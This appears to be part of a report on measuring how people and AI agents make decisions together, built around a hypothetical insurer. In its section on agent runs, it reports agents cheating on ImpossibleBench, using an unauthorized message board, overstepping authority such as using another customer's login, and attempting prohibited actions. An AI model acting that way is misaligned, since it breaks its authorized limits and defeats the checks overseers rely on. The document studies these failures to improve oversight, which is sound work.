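Logs avoid some problems of surveys, but people may behave differently if they know someone is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images with help from an AI that was right 85% of the time. The best workers could expect an offer of better-paid work. All the freelancers knew an evaluator would see their accuracy, and a randomly chosen group also knew the evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

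Workers switched to the advised answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was 79.1% in private but 76.4% when switching was visible, because they rejected advice that would have helped them. They had some reason to worry about being seen switching. When Almog later had workers rate one another, they penalized three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended on choosing an accurate partner.

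The experiment measured reliance but not stated trust. It suggests that if the insurer published each reviewer's acceptance rate, reviewers could override the AI just to show independence. Managers would do better to judge reviewers on audited errors and tell them so, though the workers in Almog's experiment held back from relying on the AI even when they knew they were judged on accuracy.

### Lee's case for logs over self-reports

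In March 2026, Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposed judging people and AI systems by records of what they do together instead of by the model's accuracy or users' stated trust. The argument has three parts:

1. Accuracy is not safety. An accurate model can still persuade someone to abandon a right decision.
2. Trust is not reliance. People may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, or ignore one they trust when a case is critical.
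3. Good performance is not readiness. Someone who copies a system's answers will do well until the system meets cases it gets wrong.

Lee therefore sorts measures into four groups: the quality of final decisions, reliance, harm, and learning over time. The reliance group includes the slope and the share of cases "changed to wrong", in which a person first makes the right decision but abandons it after seeing the AI's output.

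This last measure can change what an organization does about missed errors. Suppose the insurer has reviewers record their own decisions on 1,000 claims before seeing the agent's recommendations, and the agent is wrong on 200. The reviewers accept 80 of the wrong recommendations, the usual 40%. In 50 of those cases they had already made the same mistake, and in 30 they had been right and changed their minds. Warning reviewers about the agent could prevent the 30 errors, but preventing the other 50 requires better training in claims.

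The studies of trust and reliance support the second part of the argument well. But Lee calls the framework a starting point that still needs testing in each field. Many of its measures require an initial human decision, which takes extra time and which most workplaces don't record. Asking for one may also make reviewers more careful than usual. The measures also require correct answers. When those are slow or expensive to get, Lee suggests sampling or using substitutes such as disagreement rates. Disagreement rates are a weak substitute for the same reason that raw override rates are.

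Logged acceptances can overstate reliance. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* cites a study in which developers accepted 82% of an AI tool's suggestions but kept only 52% in the final code. Logs also can't replace surveys for learning what people think. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring trust from doctors' and quiz-takers' recorded behavior, and none was accurate enough to identify moments of high or low trust.

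### Whether claimants think the process is fair

Claimants' trust depends partly on whether they think the decision is fair. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) distinguishes this judgment from formal criteria, such as equal error rates between groups, and suggests that people judge a system by how they think it works. A claimant who wrongly believes that the agent uses their postcode may think a correct denial is unfair. Another may accept a wrong denial because the letter sounds reasonable.

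People who get what they want are also likely to think better of the process, so an overall fairness score can rise just because the insurer pays more claims. Suppose claimants the agent pays rate its fairness at 6 out of 7, and those it denies rate it at 3. With 80,000 payments and 10,000 denials, the average is 5.67. A clearer letter that raised the rating among denied claimants to 4 would increase the average to 5.78, but paying half the denied claims regardless of merit would increase it to 5.83. The insurer should therefore report fairness separately for paid and denied claimants, and test a new letter by sending it to a random selection of denied claimants.

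There is some evidence that being able to appeal a decision affects perceived fairness more than human review does. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but which found no evidence that human oversight did. Oversight may still have an effect, but an insurer can't assume that mentioning a reviewer will reassure people.

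Human involvement can change how people act on AI advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a field experiment at a large German savings bank. Customers made an investment decision, received advice and then decided again. The bank told some that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received joint advice from the banker and the AI, but it was labelled as coming from a banker.

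Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for risky investments. The joint advice was no worse on average, but any improvement was too small to explain the difference. Customers followed it about as closely when the label mentioned only a banker. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable, but found no evidence that it made them expect better advice. Customers gained from following the joint advice more closely because it was good. A reviewer's name on the insurer's denial letters might have the same effect, leading some claimants to accept wrong denials they would otherwise have appealed.

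Explanations have a similar risk if people can't act on them. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that researchers should study how explanations affect perceived fairness together with people's ability to contest the decision, because claimants need to know how a decision was made to argue against it. The insurer could randomly vary both the explanation and how prominently the letter describes the appeal process, then compare the letters on fairness ratings and on the share of wrong denials that people appealed. A letter that raised the ratings but lowered that share would have made the process worse.

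### Trust as an outcome but not a target

There are good reasons to keep measuring trust. Claimants have an interest in a process they can accept as fair, even if a different one would have paid them the same amount. A hospital might also gain little from an accurate system that its staff disliked. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations. And a sudden fall in reviewers' trust could alert the insurer to a fault before an audit finds it.

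Making higher trust a target is riskier, because an organization can raise trust without improving its system. In one experiment, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what only they knew. At the insurer, a reviewer might ignore a plumber's reputation for false invoices because the agent's explanation sounds thorough.

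A trust target could also discourage honesty about mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people trusted a human adviser less when the adviser made errors, and were less willing to use them again. That is reasonable, but a manager paid to raise trust would have a motive to hide errors.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly aim for appropriate reliance or warranted trust instead of maximum trust. The insurer could apply this by checking its audits whenever trust changes a lot. If reviewers' trust fell after an update that had doubled the agent's errors, the insurer should fix the agent rather than try to raise their trust in it.

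## Reading the measures together

The insurer's measures all describe the same 100,000 claims, so it can add up its wrong decisions from the first recommendation to the last appeal:

| Step | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| If the agent had decided every claim | 5,000 |
| Reviewers fix | −1,200 |
| Reviewers introduce | +300 |
| **Before appeals** | **4,100** |
| Appeals fix | −270 |
| Appeals introduce | +30 |
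| **After appeals** | **3,860** |

Of the 4,100 errors before appeals, 3,000 are on claims the agent decided alone. The other 1,100 are on claims that people reviewed, where reviewers missed 800 errors and introduced 300. The appeals cover only the agent's own denials. Review and appeals together remove less than a quarter of the agent's 5,000 errors. More than half of the remaining errors are wrong payments the agent made alone, which no reviewer saw and no claimant has a reason to report.

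### A second month that looks better

In the second month the agent again makes 5,000 wrong recommendations on 100,000 claims, but the insurer escalates fewer claims, sending only 5,000 to reviewers. Of those, 1,200 have a wrong recommendation. Reviewers override 480 of the wrong recommendations and 38 of the right ones.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Claims escalated | 10,000 | 5,000 |
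| Override rate | 15% | 10.4% |
| Appropriate share of overrides | 80% | 93% |
| Escalation precision | 20% | 24% |
| Escalation recall | 40% | 24% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers caught | 60% | 40% |
| Errors on claims the agent decided alone | 3,000 (3.3%) | 3,800 (4.0%) |
| Errors on reviewed claims | 1,100 | 758 |
| All errors before appeals | 4,100 | 4,558 |

The insurer makes 458 more wrong decisions, a rise of 11%. At the earlier prices of $15 a review and $500 an error, it saves $75,000 on reviews but loses $229,000 to the extra errors. A manager who saw only the first four rows would probably still report progress, because reviewers have less work, disagree with the agent less often, and are nearly always right when they do.

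Precision and the agent-only error rate both rose because of the same 5,000 claims. If the two months' claims are otherwise alike, the old rule would have sent these claims to a person, and the agent was wrong on 800 of them (16%). That rate is below the old average for escalated claims (20%) but far above the average for the rest (3.3%), so moving them to the agent-only group raised the error rate in both groups, although the agent was no less accurate.

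The reviewers also caught a smaller share of errors. If they had caught the same share as in the first month, there would have been about 4,420 errors, so roughly 320 of the extra errors come from the escalation rule and 140 from the reviewers. Because the two changes interact, calculating the reviewers' effect first gives a different split, with 280 from the rule and 180 from the reviewers. The rule accounts for more of the extra errors in both calculations.

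The insurer's ordinary audit would probably miss the rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the agent-only error rate from 3.3% to 4.0%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would have to audit n claims in each month:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²
- n ≈ 12,500

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. At 20 minutes a claim, the work would take more than 4,000 hours a month. An audit of 900 claims would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the change.

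Narrower checks need far fewer cases. With about 100 planted errors a month, the insurer would have an 80% chance of noticing that reviewers' detection rate had fallen from 60% to 40%, provided the planted errors were equally hard in both months. It could also keep running the old escalation rule without acting on it, and audit 200 of the 5,000 claims the rule would have escalated. If experts found 32 wrong decisions, the estimated error rate would be 16%, give or take 5 percentage points. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the 10.6% at which a review pays for itself, so the insurer would have good reason to restore the old rule.

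### Patterns with more than one explanation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how far AI companies automate their own research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that metrics are most useful in combination, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. They would worry more if a company both used AI for more high-stakes decisions and found more defects in AI-generated work than if only one of these happened. But a combination of measures can have several explanations, so an organization needs a check to distinguish between them.

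| Pattern | Rival explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall and reversals on appeal rise | Reviewers miss more wrong denials, or claimants bring better evidence | Plant errors in the review queue, and record which reversals relied on new evidence |
| Few overrides and few appeals, but most appeals succeed | The system is usually right and only people with strong cases appeal, or staff can't disagree and people don't know they can appeal | Audit denials that nobody appealed |
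| Escalations fall and harm stays level | The agent has improved, or the harm has not come to light yet | Audit claims that the old rule would have escalated |
| Reviewers' trust and acceptance both rise | The agent has improved, or reviewers check less | Compare acceptance of right and wrong outputs |
| Closed cases and repeat contacts both rise | More customers have several problems, or the agent closes cases too early | Read a random sample of repeat contacts |
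| Corrections rise and the audited error rate stays level | Staff find more of the same errors, or the auditors overlook a new kind | See whether auditors had passed any of the decisions that staff later corrected |

A lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth describes something close to the second pattern. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to project how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*). People have since quoted the 90% as the algorithm's error rate, although it covers only the denials that patients appealed.

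The evidence is better on whether staff could disagree. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* summarizes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees who departed from the projections risked losing their jobs. The company said the algorithm was only a guide. But if staff could be dismissed for disagreeing, their low rate of disagreement is not evidence that the algorithm was right. The lawsuit's claims remain allegations. An independent audit of denials that patients did not appeal would still be the best way to find the error rate.

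### When the mix of claims changes

A measure can get worse overall while improving for every type of case, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose the insurer updates its agent just before a storm. The agent becomes more accurate on both simple and complex claims, but it receives twice as many complex ones:

| Decided alone | Claims before | Wrong before | Claims after | Wrong after |
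|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80,000 | 1,600 (2.0%) | 70,000 | 1,260 (1.8%) |
| Complex | 10,000 | 1,400 (14.0%) | 20,000 | 2,400 (12.0%) |
| All | 90,000 | 3,000 (3.3%) | 90,000 | 3,660 (4.1%) |

To separate the agent's accuracy from the mix of claims, the insurer can apply the new error rates to the old mix:

- Adjusted error rate = old share of simple claims × new error rate + old share of complex claims × new error rate
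- (8/9 × 1.8%) + (1/9 × 12%) = 2.9%

With the mix held constant, the error rate fell from 3.3% to 2.9%, so undoing the update would be a mistake. The unadjusted rate was 4.1%, almost the same as in the second month, when the insurer did have to undo a change. A manager who saw only the unadjusted rate could not tell whether to undo the update.

The adjustment works only for differences that the insurer records, and only if the agent can't affect the categories. If the insurer sorted claims by the agent's own confidence, an update could move claims between categories and distort the comparison. The unadjusted figure still matters, because 660 more claims ended in a wrong decision and the insurer may need extra reviewers until the storm claims are finished.

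### Linking records and finding causes

The insurer can't tell from monthly totals, for example, how many of the second month's successful appeals concerned claims that the old rule would have escalated. To find out, it has to link each appeal to the original recommendation, the agent version and the rule that applied.

Chan and colleagues propose a record that would suit many organizations. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work and note whether a person reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. It could then compare defect rates at different levels of review. An insurer could use the same record to see whether quick reviews miss more errors. The comparison alone wouldn't prove that speed caused the misses, since reviewers may spend longer on the claims that are hardest to get right.

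The unit of counting must also stay the same. The US Social Security Administration found that it had been counting automated responses on its phone line instead of calls, so one call could add several to the total. It changed its method in April 2025 (SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025)). An insurer that counted each message from its agent as a case could make the same mistake.

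Linked records show what happened to each claim but not what would have happened under a different rule. For example, the audit of 200 claims would show how often the agent was wrong on claims it no longer escalates, but not whether reviewers would have noticed the errors. The insurer could find out by randomly sending some of the 5,000 claims to reviewers. If reviewers performed as they did in the first month, wrong decisions on the reviewed claims should fall from 16% to about 9.6%. Experts would have to audit about 420 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

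The insurer can use the same method to test why reviewers began to miss more errors. It could randomly give some reviewers more time per claim and plant the same errors in everyone's queue. If extra time made no difference, it could test training or how the screen presents the recommendation. It should not randomly withhold review where a mistake could cause someone to lose their home, because learning a little faster would not justify that risk.

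### Runs that can end in several ways

An agent working on a task may make many attempts before it finishes. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models such a run as ending with whichever of three events happens first: approved completion, a safe stop in which the agent gives up or asks a person, or an action with an effect outside its authority. If none has happened when the agent reaches its maximum number of attempts, the run is unfinished.

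Let s, g and e be the chances of completion, a safe stop and an unauthorized outcome on each attempt, and let h be their sum. If these chances stay constant, then for a limit of K attempts:

- Chance of an unauthorized outcome = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose the insurer's agent has 10 attempts to get a missing invoice from a builder's website. On each attempt it has a 10% chance of getting the invoice, a 2% chance of stopping safely and a 3% chance of doing something unauthorized, such as using another customer's login.

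| | Completed | Safe stop | Unauthorized | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 53.5% | 10.7% | 16.1% | 19.7% |
| The agent never stops safely | 57.8% | 0% | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Chance of a safe stop rises to 10% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| The invoice isn't on the website | 0% | 16.1% | 24.1% | 59.9% |

Preventing safe stops raises the completion rate, which a manager could present as an improvement. It also raises the rate of unauthorized outcomes, because runs last longer and the agent has more chances to overstep, even though it is no more likely to do so on any one attempt. Making safe stops more common lowers both rates. When the task is impossible, 24.1% of runs end in an unauthorized outcome within 10 attempts, and 60% would do so if the insurer set no limit on attempts.

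Real agents' chances of overstepping may change from one attempt to the next, so the formula is better for understanding how the rates interact than for forecasting them. But Bouke reports evidence that impossible tasks matter. In one OpenAI evaluation, agents used an unauthorized message board to discuss their tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If the insurer's unauthorized outcomes suddenly rise, it should check whether something, such as a website outage, has made its agent's tasks impossible.

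Giving agents a way to stop may also help. In ImpossibleBench, a test whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person. Bouke points out that the result fits the model but doesn't prove it, because the option to flag tasks may also have changed how the agent approached them.

The insurer should count attempts to stop as well as successful stops. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a test, but the command failed because of a configuration mistake, and the model then tried to give up seven more times. A log of completed stops would have shown none of these attempts. Blocked attempts to overstep are just as useful to count. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. The insurer's 12 payments above the limit are only the ones that went through.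 If its payment system blocked hundreds more, a fault in that system could quickly let many more through.

Researchers rarely record all of these measures. Of the 102 agent safety evaluations that Bouke examined, 87 recorded unauthorized effects or broken task rules, but only 26 fully treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. Seventy-nine counted running out of attempts as an ordinary failure. A second reader disagreed with some of these classifications, but counting every doubtful case in the evaluations' favor would raise the number that did both only from 20 to 27.

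### One score or several limits

An executive who receives seven measures may reasonably ask for a single score that combines them. Such a score makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent, and it stops managers from reporting only the measures that improved. To create it, an organization must also decide how much each measure matters.

A badly chosen score can be worse than none because it can improve while results get worse. Suppose the insurer averages the share of claims closed without a person, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, the share of overrides that are appropriate and escalation precision. Its score rises from 69 in the first month to 75 in the second, while errors rise by 11%. A score based on costs correctly ranks the second month as worse. At $15 a review and $500 an error, the total cost before appeals rises from $2.20 million to about $2.35 million.

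Even the cost score allows many small savings to offset one catastrophic loss. In the insurer's calculation, an update that prevented 600 ordinary errors would save $300,000, enough to offset a family's loss of a $300,000 home. Srivastava therefore rejects any overall risk score and sets separate limits before testing begins. A system passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within the limit, and no business benefit can make up for breaking an absolute prohibition.

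In an invented example from Srivastava, the plan allows at most 10% of forced attempts at an excessive refund to succeed. None of 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper limit of the 95% interval is 13.7%, so the result is inconclusive. After the company adds an independent check, none of 60 attempts succeeds and the upper limit falls to 6.0%, which passes. A score based only on the number of successful attempts would have made the two results look equally good.

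Separate limits have weaknesses too. If an organization watches ten independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that month. Limits also don't show which of two acceptable systems is better, and nobody has tested whether Srivastava's method leads to better decisions. The insurer could combine the two approaches by setting a few limits on severe harm, unauthorized payments and wrongful denials in each language group, then using the cost score to choose among the versions that pass.

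### When a measure becomes a target

People can improve a targeted measure without falsifying anything. The Social Security Administration aimed to reduce its "average speed of answer" on the phone. The figure fell from 13 minutes in October 2024 to 7 minutes in September 2025, and the agency's Office of the Inspector General found it accurate. But the agency counted callers who accepted its first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September, people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took about 62. Over the year, 23.8 million callers received a callback and 9.3 million stayed on the line. If September had the same mix, callers that month took about 50 minutes on average to reach an employee.

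The agency's definition is partly reasonable, since people waiting for a callback can do other things. The other two waiting times also fell by more than 40% over the year, so service did improve. The commissioner told lawmakers that another reason for changing the published measures was to avoid discouraging people from calling, which is a different aim from telling callers how long they will wait (Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025)).

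Some of the improvement may have come from taking staff away from work that the phone figures don't cover. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to its national phone line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. Those employees did no field office work on those days. Managers said they had found no major problems, but the auditors did not check. The agency's survey found that 87% of respondents had their problem solved on first contact, but the agency did not survey callers who dealt only with automation. Automation was handling almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before.

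At naviHealth, agreement with the algorithm was itself the target. The AI Incident Database reports that the company told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the projected days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Under such a target, disagreement can become rarer even if the algorithm gets worse. The insurer's own measures would be just as easy to improve in the wrong way:

| Target | Easy way to meet it | Check that would reveal it |
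|---|---|---|
| Complete more cases | Close a case when the claimant stops replying | Repeat contacts through any channel |
| Reduce overrides | Punish reviewers who disagree | Share of planted errors caught |
| Reduce harm | Stop calling claimants to ask what happened | Follow-up of a random sample |
| Reduce unauthorized outcomes | Raise the agent's payment limit | A dated log of changes to its authority |
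| Reduce escalations | Let the agent decide harder claims | Audit of claims it no longer escalates |
| Reduce reversals on appeal | Reject more appeals | Blind second review of upheld denials |
| Raise claimants' trust | Survey people soon after paying them | Separate scores for people who were denied |

These checks work best if someone outside the claims department chooses the samples. Srivastava also wants some audits to be random, whatever an organization's monitoring priorities, because the organization could otherwise assume that areas it hasn't checked have no problems. But reviewers who learn to recognize planted claims by their old dates will catch nearly all of them and still miss real errors. The insurer should therefore keep changing the planted claims and compare the results with blind second reviews.
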